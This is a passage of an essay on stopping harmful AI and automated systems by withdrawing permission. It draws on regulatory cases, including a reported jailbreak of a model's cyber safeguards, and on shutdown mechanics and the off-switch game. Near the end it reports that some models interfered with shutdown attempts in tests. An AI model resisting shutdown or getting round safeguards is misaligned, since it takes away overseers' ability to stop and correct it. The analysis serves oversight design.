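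Withdrawing permission also doesn't require anyone to find a guilty individual, which answers Matthias's worry about blaming people for what they could not foresee. When a driver's eyesight fails, the authorities take away her licence without suggesting that she did anything wrong, because a licence depends on being fit to drive. A firm that can't control its agent is unfit to use it in the same sense. The 300 carers may still want compensation, and they may think the manager behaved badly. On this view, compensation is a matter of liability and the manager's behaviour is a matter of moral responsibility, and the law can deal with both without adding anything to what accountability requires.

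## What happened when permission was withdrawn

That case rests partly on the claims that withdrawing permission stops the harm and that the threat of withdrawal makes firms careful. Authorities have rarely stopped an AI system that the public was already using, but California and Italy did so in 2023, and the US government in 2026. The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner in 2019 is a useful comparison from outside AI because it lasted much longer and investigators have documented it in far more detail.

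### Cruise robotaxis in California

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian there and fled. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, according to Silicon Republic's *California suspends Cruise's robotaxi permit over safety risks* (2023).

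The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, met with Cruise the next day. By the DMV's account, the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shared the material promptly, as *Cruise shuts down self driving cars due to California safety concerns* reports.

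On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test cars without a driver. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives two main reasons: the cars were not safe for the public, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The suspension took effect immediately and had no set end. The DMV told Cruise what it would have to do to get the permits back, and let it keep testing with a safety driver. The video showed that the software had moved the car, so the DMV could suspend the permits without finding out why.

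Cruise soon halted its driverless taxis across the United States, although the order covered only California. But the taxis had kept carrying passengers in San Francisco for three weeks after the crash, including the 11 days after the DMV obtained the full video.

The explanation came from Exponent, an engineering consultancy hired by Cruise, which found that the car had mistaken the collision for a side impact. The software usually responded to a side impact by pulling out of traffic, so it did that instead of staying put. In November Cruise recalled all 950 of its driverless cars under federal road-safety law to correct this behaviour. It estimated that without the correction, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

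Cruise also hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine what it had told the authorities. The firm reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the whole video at several meetings but had trouble with the internet connection, and that nobody described the dragging aloud. It criticised Cruise's leaders, but did not find that they had set out to deceive anyone. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had given the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration a false report, which left out the dragging, to influence that agency's investigation. It paid a criminal fine of $500,000. It had already agreed to pay the agency $1.5 million and a Californian commission $112,500.

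These penalties add up to about $2.1 million. GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the robotaxi business. Cruise still had not regained its driverless permits. The suspension evidently cost the company far more than the fines did, which supports the view that firms fear losing permission more than paying fines. But the suspension doesn't fully explain the closure. GM said the business would need too much more time and money in an increasingly competitive market.

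Some of the consequences fell on Cruise's employees. The company cut about 900 jobs, roughly a quarter of its staff, two months after the suspension. The DMV's order gave the injured woman no compensation, so she had to get it from Cruise, in a settlement that news reports put at $8 million or more.

### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations (PPC Land, *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*). Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, imposed an "immediate temporary limitation" (Lewis Silkin, *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again*, 2025). OpenAI had to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy.

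Besides the breach, the Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training its models on that data, and did nothing to keep children out. The Garante could see most of this on the company's website and sign-up page, so it could act without knowing how the model produced an answer.

OpenAI blocked access from Italy within about a day. Unlike Cruise, it kept its service running everywhere else, because it could estimate users' locations from their IP addresses. The block mainly hurt Italian users, whom the order was meant to protect, although OpenAI refunded those who had paid for a subscription that March.

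In April the Garante set out its terms for lifting the order. OpenAI had to publish a proper privacy notice, state a valid legal basis for training, let people object to the use of their data and ask for it to be corrected or deleted, and make users confirm their age. It also had to introduce a system to verify ages and run a campaign in the Italian media explaining how it used people's data, but these had later deadlines. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after it went offline in Italy.

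The Garante therefore allowed the service back before OpenAI had met every condition, and its later decision suggests that this was a mistake. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order on OpenAI* lists the lack of age verification and the failure to launch the campaign the Garante had ordered among the alleged breaches. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations in collecting users personal data*, published when the fine was announced that December, reported that the Garante also found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis. OpenAI also had to run a new six-month campaign.

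The Court of Rome suspended the Italian authority's decision against OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's EUR15m fine and it wasn't even close* reports that the ruling rests almost entirely on one procedural finding, that the Italian authority had no power to decide the case. OpenAI had no EU office when the investigation began, but it had one in Ireland by the time of the fine, and the GDPR generally gives the lead in cross-border cases to the authority where a company has its main EU base.

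The court did not clear OpenAI of the alleged breaches, so whether the company had a legal basis for its training remains open. The ordinary proceedings took almost three years and left no fine, no campaign and no ruling on the central issue. The temporary order changed what OpenAI told its Italian users within a month, but it produced only the easy changes, such as notices and forms. The model that people used on 28 April had been trained on the same data as the one the Garante had stopped.

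### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer, and the company offered it only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) cites media reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the jailbreak with senior officials on 11 June. The next day, officials and Anthropic held several calls. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model.

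The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, in any country, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, and they were off worldwide by midnight, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably verify users' nationality in real time. American customers therefore lost access too, although the order did not bar them from using the models.

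#### The reasons each side gave

Anthropic complained that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It said it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities.

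Lutnick's letter did give a general reason. Officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters, which saw a copy three days later (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026). This reason covers who might misuse the models, but not what these models could do for them that other models could not. So Anthropic may have been right that details were missing, and Lutnick may still have had a reason.

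The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic could have avoided the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. In the same article, a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything and said that the first call gave no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Both accounts may be partly true, because a company that asks for evidence before acting can look obstructive to officials who believe the danger is urgent.

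The most important dispute is about what the jailbreak unlocked. Fox Business reports that the administration believes Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers also got Fable 5 to write code that exploited one of them, and every other model Anthropic tried, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

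CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* agrees that the abilities in Amazon's report were not cutting-edge, but the test results it cites come from Anthropic. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. The letter provides some independent evidence, although many signatories presumably wanted to use the model.

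#### What the government did not publish

On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked for the factual basis for the order and the technical evaluations behind it. They also asked whether other models had the same abilities, whether the department had tested those models by the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the restriction. A developer trying to avoid a similar order would have needed the same answers.

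Jeffrey Kessler, who heads export controls at the Commerce Department, gave a partial answer in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told a House committee, according to S&P Global (2026), but on an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He confirmed that other government departments had not reviewed the order beforehand and said no such review was required.

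He did not describe what CAISI had found. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that was CAISI's opinion of the original safeguards, it is hard to see why the government had to stop the model within hours. But this is Anthropic's summary of a regulator's opinion, published after the two sides had resolved their dispute. Nolan also mentions a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said that the White House had not raised the matter with it.

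No court examined the order either. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government because its developers in Canada had lost access to the models. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access To Top-Tier Anthropic Models* reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion ended the case once the government had withdrawn the order, according to Sawicki's *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026). Its challenge was serious, because the department's earlier guidance did not treat remote access to software as an export, as the law firm Mayer Brown had pointed out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

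#### The terms of return

Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June he let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. This gave access to around 100 organisations, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and access began to return the next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the model. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so customers have more legitimate requests refused. If Anthropic is right that weaker models can do the same work, an attacker loses very little, because she can use one of those instead.

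The published conditions were mostly about cooperation. Lutnick wrote in his letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) adds that the department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to do this or circumstances changed. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the company is keeping these promises, whereas anyone could check whether ChatGPT's sign-up page asked for the user's age.

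The episode did affect how another developer behaved. OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and first gave it to a small group of vetted partners. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the government's voluntary process for new models. This is evidence that the threat of withdrawal at least gets firms to consult officials first. But Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, whom Nolan quotes, warned that AI companies might also become less open with the government about their models.

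### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with an automated function called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing too steeply upwards. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and if that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing's engineers had written MCAS as ordinary software and understood how it worked. The company could have explained it to pilots but left it out of their manual.

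A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018. In the following weeks Boeing told airlines about MCAS and began to redesign it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, estimated in an internal analysis that without a fix, the worldwide fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond to a fault like the one on the Lion Air flight and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

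An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed on 10 March 2019, bringing the number of deaths from the two crashes to 346. China and the EU grounded the aircraft within two days. The FAA followed with an emergency order on 13 March, according to its *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020). It acted on satellite data and wreckage that suggested a link between the crashes, long before investigators had finished. The order took effect immediately, but it came four and a half months after the first crash.

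The grounding lasted 20 months, the longest in commercial aviation, according to *U.S. ends Boeing 737 MAX flight ban after crash probes* (Shepardson and Johnson, 2020). Boeing could not deliver finished MAX jets until it satisfied the FAA, which used the time to look beyond the original fault. In June 2019, FAA pilots found in a simulator that a failure in a flight-control computer could also push the nose down, and that some crews might not recover in time. Boeing redesigned that part of the system too.

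When the FAA lifted the order on 18 November 2020, it issued a directive listing the work that each aircraft needed before it could fly. MCAS now had to compare two sensors and could act only once each time they indicated a problem. Airlines also had to reroute some wiring and carry out a test flight. Every American airline that flew the aircraft needed FAA approval for its revised pilot training, according to AINonline's *FAA Lifts Grounding Order for Boeing 737 Max* (2020). The FAA's head, Steve Dickson, said he had "100 percent confidence" in the aircraft. Some of the victims' families remained critical and thought the FAA was too close to Boeing, according to Flying's *FAA approves 737 Max service*.

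The grounding made the aircraft safer, but it took accident investigations, a congressional inquiry and a criminal case to establish why pilots had not known about MCAS. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA staff who decided what training crews needed. As a result, the manuals and training materials did not cover MCAS properly. A jury later acquitted the only pilot prosecutors tried. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion, of which roughly $1.8 billion went to airlines, $500 million to the victims' families and the rest to the government as a penalty. The families also brought civil claims, and in 2021 Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash.

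In 2024 the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement, and a judge dismissed the criminal case in November 2025 after the two sides made a new agreement. Earlier, in January 2024, a panel had blown out of a newer version of the 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts, a failure unrelated to MCAS. The grounding had corrected the design of MCAS, but it evidently had not fixed every problem in how the company built aircraft.

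Boeing lost more than $20 billion, and when the grounding ended it had about 450 finished jets it had been unable to deliver, according to Business Traveler USA's *FAA Lifts Ban on 737 Max* (2020). Airlines and suppliers also suffered, though most had done nothing wrong.

### What withdrawal achieved and what other proceedings achieved

These four cases are too few to show how often withdrawal works, and they became well known partly because they were dramatic or went badly. A regulator that quietly restricts a product for a fortnight gets little attention, and when a firm fixes a fault because it fears losing its permission, there is no withdrawal to study. The cases are better evidence of what a withdrawal can do and what tends to need some other procedure.

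| Case | Time out of service | Main source of the explanation | Source of compensation | Source of changes to the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | Driverless permits never regained | Reviews that Cruise commissioned, then a criminal case | Private settlement | Recall under federal law |
| ChatGPT in Italy | 4 weeks | The Garante's investigation, though a court annulled the decision | Refunds to subscribers only | Conditions for return |
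| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 19 days for the public | Mostly Anthropic's own account | None reported | New classifier developed during talks |
| Boeing 737 MAX | 20 months | Accident investigators, Congress and prosecutors | Criminal agreement and civil claims | Conditions for return |

All four authorities acted before anyone had a full explanation, so the first premise of the case for withdrawal holds up well. Three of them had evidence that others could examine at the time or soon afterwards: a video, a website and the track of an aircraft. In the Anthropic case, the public has had to choose between the company's tests and the government's assurance that it had made an assessment. An authority may not need to explain a system to stop it, but people can't judge whether the decision was right unless the authority gives its reasons.

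Withdrawal also stopped each system quickly once the authority had decided. Most of the avoidable delay came before that decision. The second MAX crash happened while the FAA was waiting for Boeing's fix, and Cruise's cars stayed on the road while the DMV worked out what Cruise had not shown it. The power to withdraw permission is of limited use when the authority depends on the firm for information and does not get it.

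The Boeing case is the strongest evidence that withdrawing permission can make a system safer. The FAA specified the changes, checked them and kept the aircraft grounded until the changes were ready. The Garante also specified changes, but it lifted its restriction too early and then had to rely on a fine that did not last. Cruise's recall rested on a separate law, so it could have happened without the suspension, although a company that wants its permits back has an extra reason to act promptly. The withdrawal of Fable 5 did lead to a technical change, but whether that made anyone safer depends on what the jailbreak unlocked, which is disputed.

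Withdrawing permission did much less to reveal who had known what. It may have helped indirectly, because Cruise commissioned its two reviews while it was trying to regain regulators' trust. But Cruise's own lawyers did not go as far as the admission that prosecutors later obtained. Prosecutors also established that Boeing's staff had deceived the FAA. People seldom volunteer such facts to recover a permit, especially if the facts are a reason to refuse it.

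None of the four orders compensated the people already harmed. The woman in San Francisco and the families of the crash victims got money through settlements, a criminal agreement and civil claims. Withdrawal can make compensation harder to obtain if it ruins the firm that owes it. GM and Boeing were large enough to pay, but the imagined heating company with 2,000 flooded homes would not be.

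## Whether the system can in fact be stopped

The systems in these four cases were fairly easy to reach. Cruise ran its own taxis, OpenAI and Anthropic hosted their own models, and airlines knew where all their 737 MAX aircraft were, so each order went to firms that could carry it out quickly. The claim that withdrawal stops the harm is harder to defend when a system acts in fractions of a second, runs in places nobody has listed, or does work that other people can't manage without.

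### From the order to a standstill

Suppose the FCA orders the lender on a Friday afternoon to stop using its agent. Somebody has already detected the fault and decided to act, which took months in the carers' case. The lender's staff now have to carry out the order.

The operators first need to find every running copy of the system, because what they call "the agent" is many processes handling applications in parallel. There may also be a test copy that an engineer connected to real data, an overnight job that clears the backlog, and a reserve site that starts automatically whenever the main one goes down. The reserve site could undo the shutdown within minutes, because it starts whether the cause is a power cut or a regulator's order.

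Staff can contain a forgotten copy of the agent by cancelling the passwords or digital keys it needs to fetch credit records, send letters and pay out loans. The copy can still calculate scores but can't act on them, so the lender should cancel the keys before it searches for copies. This works only if the agent has its own keys. If the engineers let it share an account with the loan officers, cancelling that account also locks out the people who are supposed to take over.

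The agent will also leave work unfinished. It may have approved 200 loans that the lender has not yet paid out, and some of those borrowers may need the money on Monday to complete a house purchase. An employee has to review each loan and honour, correct or cancel it. If the agent kept no record of how far it had got, she will have to work this out from bank statements and copies of letters.

The system then has to reach a safe state, in which the lender can leave it without causing new harm. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that halts them in such a state. Which state is safe depends on what the system does. A trading program that stops halfway may leave an investor holding shares they meant to sell. Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian during a manoeuvre meant to get it safely out of traffic. If the lender sends no letters at all, an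 applicant who hears nothing for three weeks has in effect been refused. The lender should at least tell applicants about the delay and pay out the loans it has properly approved.

Finally, people or another system must take over the work. At half an hour per application, 12,000 applications a day would require 750 loan officers working eight hours each. If the lender has kept a simple scorecard and can use it to decide 10,000 of them, it needs 125 officers for the rest. If it has neither the officers nor a scorecard, it can obey the order only if it stops lending.

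McKee (2026) argues in *Who Can Say No?* that an organisation has control only if somebody can notice a serious problem, object to the decision, halt the system and undo what was done. That person must also stand to lose something by failing to act. It is sensible to include reversal, since much of the work at the lender begins after the agent has stopped. McKee also wants organisations to show that somebody has used or tested the stop mechanism. The lender could do this by switching the agent off on an ordinary working day and timing each step. It would probably discover the shared account or the reserve site during the test, when it could simply switch the agent back on.

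### Hosted models, public weights and other firms' systems

An order to stop a system is easiest to carry out when one company hosts the model. As Mondaq notes, nearly all AI systems now run in third-party data centres, where the supplier can disconnect one customer or everybody at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Choosing a model hosted in Britain would not protect a British lender, because a foreign supplier can shut the service down from abroad. Software on a customer's own machines is harder to stop, because the supplier needs a way into them that the customer has not disabled.

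A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer shut the model down, because anyone can download the file and run it on their own computers, and the developer can't delete those copies. The FCA could still order the lender to stop using such a model, because the lender is a known firm with an office and a licence it could lose. But an order against the model itself would stop only the people who obey it, and the authorities are rarely worried about those people.

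Public models may also limit what an authority gains by withdrawing a hosted one. In her speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that open models may be only four to eight months behind the most advanced closed ones, and that people can breach their safeguards. An authority that withdraws a closed model because of its capabilities may therefore gain less than a year before anyone can download something similar. That could still give software companies time to fix the weaknesses that the model can exploit.

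An agent can also work through accounts at many other firms. A household's shopping agent might run on one company's model, log in to a supermarket's website and pay with a card from a bank. Each firm can stop its own part but may not know about the others. Denton points out in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* that such systems often have no single physical off-switch. He works in payments at the Bank of England and wrote this on a blog where its staff give their own views.

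Denton suggests cutting off an agent's money instead. A small number of banks, card networks and payment companies handle most transactions and already block payments to enforce sanctions and laws against money laundering. They could register the accounts that agents control, cap how much each agent may spend, and prepare to refuse its payments in an emergency. They could relax these limits if fears about agents proved exaggerated. An agent might switch to cryptocurrency, but Denton thinks most of what it would want to buy is still tied to the regulated financial system, so authorities could watch the points where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money.

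This would work well against an agent that overspends, such as the one Denton mentions that bought a journalist a dozen eggs for $31 without asking him. It would not help the carers, because the lender's agent can refuse a loan without paying anyone, and it might do little against agents that break into computers. A bank also has to be able to tell an agent's payments from the customer's own. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), financial firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. Some have already restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts.

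### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Even a firm that runs its own software on its own servers may stop it too late. Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of American shares. On 1 August 2012, its software for sending orders to stock exchanges began making unintended trades. The software was not AI, and Knight's own staff had written it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed what happened in an October 2013 order.

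Knight had been installing new code for customers' orders, and a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once activated an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. On the server without the new code, the setting started Power Peg. The function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but Knight had moved the code that counted the shares, so Power Peg kept sending orders.

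The market opened at half past nine, and over about 45 minutes Knight's software responded to 212 customer orders by making more than 4 million trades, involving over 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight ended up with billions of dollars' worth of unintended positions and lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. It survived because investors put in $400 million within days, and it merged with a competitor the next year.

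Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The account in which the unwanted shares accumulated had a limit of $2 million, but nothing happened automatically when the total went over it.

When trading went wrong, staff tried to find the cause while the software was still running. They had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly, which started Power Peg on those servers too and increased the losses. They could have disconnected the software from the exchanges without knowing what was wrong with it. An authority can also withdraw permission without knowing what caused a fault, but Knight's staff had only minutes to realise that they should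 disconnect the software.

### The kill function in European trading rules

The EU now requires firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality" for such an emergency. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders on any exchange. It must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Without this information, it might have to cancel every order to stop one faulty algorithm.

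The regulation also covers several other steps of a shutdown:

- The firm's monitoring must produce an alert within five seconds of a problem.
- Its compliance staff must be able to use the kill function themselves, or always be in contact with somebody who can.
- When an algorithm has repeated the same strategy a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated employee turns it back on.
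- The firm must be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market, and must have another way to manage the orders and positions that remain.

A kill function would not have reversed the trades Knight had already made. If Knight's losses grew evenly, stopping after five minutes would have limited them to about $50 million instead of $460 million. The automatic limit on repetition would probably have helped more, because nobody would have had to notice the fault or decide what it meant.

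The lender could copy the automatic limit, for example by pausing the agent if refusals in any hour rise well above their usual level. It could also hold each decision before sending it, since most loan decisions can wait until the next day. Knight could not do this because a share order loses its value if it waits. In the agent's first year, staff took 12 hours to notice a serious fault, decide what to do and stop the agent. If the lender had held each letter for 12 hours before sending it, none of the 6,000 affected decisions would have reached an applicant.

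### The judgement behind the switch

Someone still has to decide what to do about faults that no automatic limit covers. The subtitle of Frazier's *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) warns that lawmakers want kill switches for AI while it remains unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. A switch can do more harm than good if the person who controls it has poor judgement.

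Suppose an AI system proposes an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Always letting it act is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2 on average. Always switching it off is worth 0. An overseer who never made a mistake would allow the good actions and block the bad ones, which is worth 6. A real overseer judges rightly with some probability q, whether the action is good or bad. Letting her decide is worth

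$$0.6\times 10q-0.4\times 20(1-q)=14q-8$$

This is positive only if q is above 8/14, or about 0.57. With an overseer who is right nine times in ten, it is 4.6. With one who tosses a coin, it is −1, so leaving the system off would be better, though letting it act every time would be worse.

Overseers don't make both kinds of mistake equally often. If an overseer allows a share a of the good actions and a share b of the bad ones, her decisions are worth 6a − 8b. If she allows every good action, she has to block more than a quarter of the bad ones for this value to be positive. A hurried reviewer might allow 99 per cent of the good actions and 80 per cent of the bad ones, making her decisions worth −0.46. Her employer would then do worse than if it had never turned the system on, even with a person in charge and a working switch.

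*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines the same choice from the AI system's side. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for a person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to serve that person's interests, but the robot is uncertain what they are. If she always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse for the robot's goal than the other two options, because she will stop it exactly when its action would harm her. In the example, waiting is worth 6, acting is worth −2, and switching itself off is worth 0. A robot built this way has a reason to leave the off-switch alone.

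That reason gets weaker if the person makes mistakes or the robot becomes more confident. If the robot assigns a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.6 to the action being good, then by its own estimate acting at once is worth 8.5, and waiting for a person who is right with probability q is worth 10.5q − 1. It should therefore wait only for someone who is right more than about 90 per cent of the time. The same calculation applies even if the robot's confidence is misplaced, which is when a person would most need the switch.

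The game also assumes that developers can give a system the right goal, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. In tests in 2025 and 2026, some models interfered with attempts to shut them down so that they could finish a task, though how often they did so varied greatly with the model and its instructions. The lender should therefore keep the means of stopping its agent, such as control over the agent's keys, in a system the agent cannot access.

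### The cost of stopping a system that others need

In the example, switching the system off is worth 0, which assumes that nobody depends on its work. Suppose people do depend on it, so that always stopping it is worth −3, while always letting it run is worth −2. An authority that compared only these two options would leave the system running, even though it does harm on average. If the firm had a fallback that raised the value of stopping to −1, the authority would have good reason to stop it. A fallback therefore affects whether anyone is willing to stop the system, as well as how much harm stopping it does.

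How long people can manage without a system depends on what it does. Mondaq describes an accountancy practice whose AI agent enters new clients' details, runs compliance checks and sends the terms of engagement. The practice might tolerate a few days without the agent, but several months could be disastrous. Mondaq argues that the sudden loss of an AI service has been foreseeable since the Fable and Mythos suspension, so firms with a legal duty to keep essential services running must plan for it and may face penalties if they don't.

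A good fallback may cost a firm more than it saves. The lender's agent earns it £40 million a year, so a month without the agent would cost about £3.3 million. Keeping 125 trained loan officers in reserve at £40,000 each would cost £5 million every year. If the lender expects no more than one such month in several years, it will save money by letting the officers go. But that calculation leaves out the applicants who need a loan during that month, and without the officers the lender can't easily stop its agent. The regulator therefore has good reason to require a fallback. The lender could reduce the expense by giving the officers other work, such as reviewing the agent's decisions, which would also keep them in practice.

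A second supplier may be cheaper than reserve staff. But the lender has tested its agent on one model, and the agent might decide many applications differently on another, so the lender would have to test the replacement in advance. The two suppliers may also rent space in the same data centre or sell access to the same underlying model. Mondaq suggests using older models where they are good enough, because governments are less likely to order their shutdown. The American order, for example, covered only Anthropic's two newest models. However, a developer may eventually retire an old model itself.

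Contracts give customers limited protection against losing a service. Anthropic's standard terms, which Mondaq quotes, let the company suspend even a lawful service if providing it would materially increase the company's costs. Customers can sometimes negotiate compensation for a suspension in a large outsourcing deal, but seldom for a standard product. EU rules on the resilience of financial firms require contracts with suppliers that support a critical function to include a transition period, during which the supplier keeps the service going while the customer moves elsewhere. This helps if the supplier wants to end the contract, but a government order to stop at once would presumably override it.

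Compensation also wouldn't help the lender process Monday's applications. For that, it needs its own copies of the agent's instructions, test files and case records, stored where the supplier can't cut off access. Mondaq recommends such backups and advises firms not to promise customers a more reliable service than suppliers promise the firms. If the lender guarantees a decision within 24 hours, it may owe applicants money for a stoppage that its supplier doesn't have to pay for.

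### The Bank of England on stopping and recovery

A central bank has to think about many firms stopping at once. In her speech at a European Central Bank conference in June 2026, Breeden considered what might happen if AI trading agents in financial markets all reacted to the same event in the same way. She asked whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, but she did not propose a particular switch. The Bank is working on simulations with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, to find out which features of agents make them herd.

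Stock exchanges already have circuit breakers. In the United States, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 share index normally halts trading for 15 minutes. Nobody has to judge why prices fell or whose orders caused the fall. A switch that stopped only AI agents would be harder to operate, because the authorities would need to know which orders came from agents and whether the agents were faulty or selling for good reasons. It could also hurt firms whose agents were reducing risk at the time. A price-triggered halt for everyone therefore seems the better starting point, though it would not stop an agent that causes harm without moving prices much.

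Breeden also asked whether financial firms need "enhanced recovery options" for their core systems. She was discussing cyberattacks, but her suggestions would also help a firm that had to stop its AI. Important firms might have to keep completely separate backup systems, or be able to rebuild their main ones quickly from scratch. One institution might also take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as in a programme that Ukraine began in 2022. The substitute bank could probably let customers withdraw cash or make payments. It would have more trouble taking over a half-finished loan application, and it couldn't help at all if it had lost the same AI model.

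In a 30 September article on the most advanced AI, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, warned that a system which improves itself could become a closed loop in which the model increasingly governs itself (Ingham, 2026, *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*). He called for rigorous tests before and after deployment to ensure that "intervention is both possible and effective". A formal regulatory framework might follow, but he did not think it was the right place to start.

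The title of Popowicz's *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (2026) is more dramatic than the passages Ingham quotes justify. In them, Bailey wants to know whether people can intervene in a system, which is a broader question than whether it has a switch. The title of Harding's *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* (2026) is closer to what he said. LBC's *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to financial security, Bank of England warns* also quotes him as saying that work to test and understand AI "must accelerate", especially as firms use models outside controlled test environments. Tests can show whether a stop mechanism works, and a regulator would want the results before relying on one. But the weakness of putting testing before regulation is that a developer that finds its model hard to stop may have no legal duty to tell anyone or to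 delay the launch.

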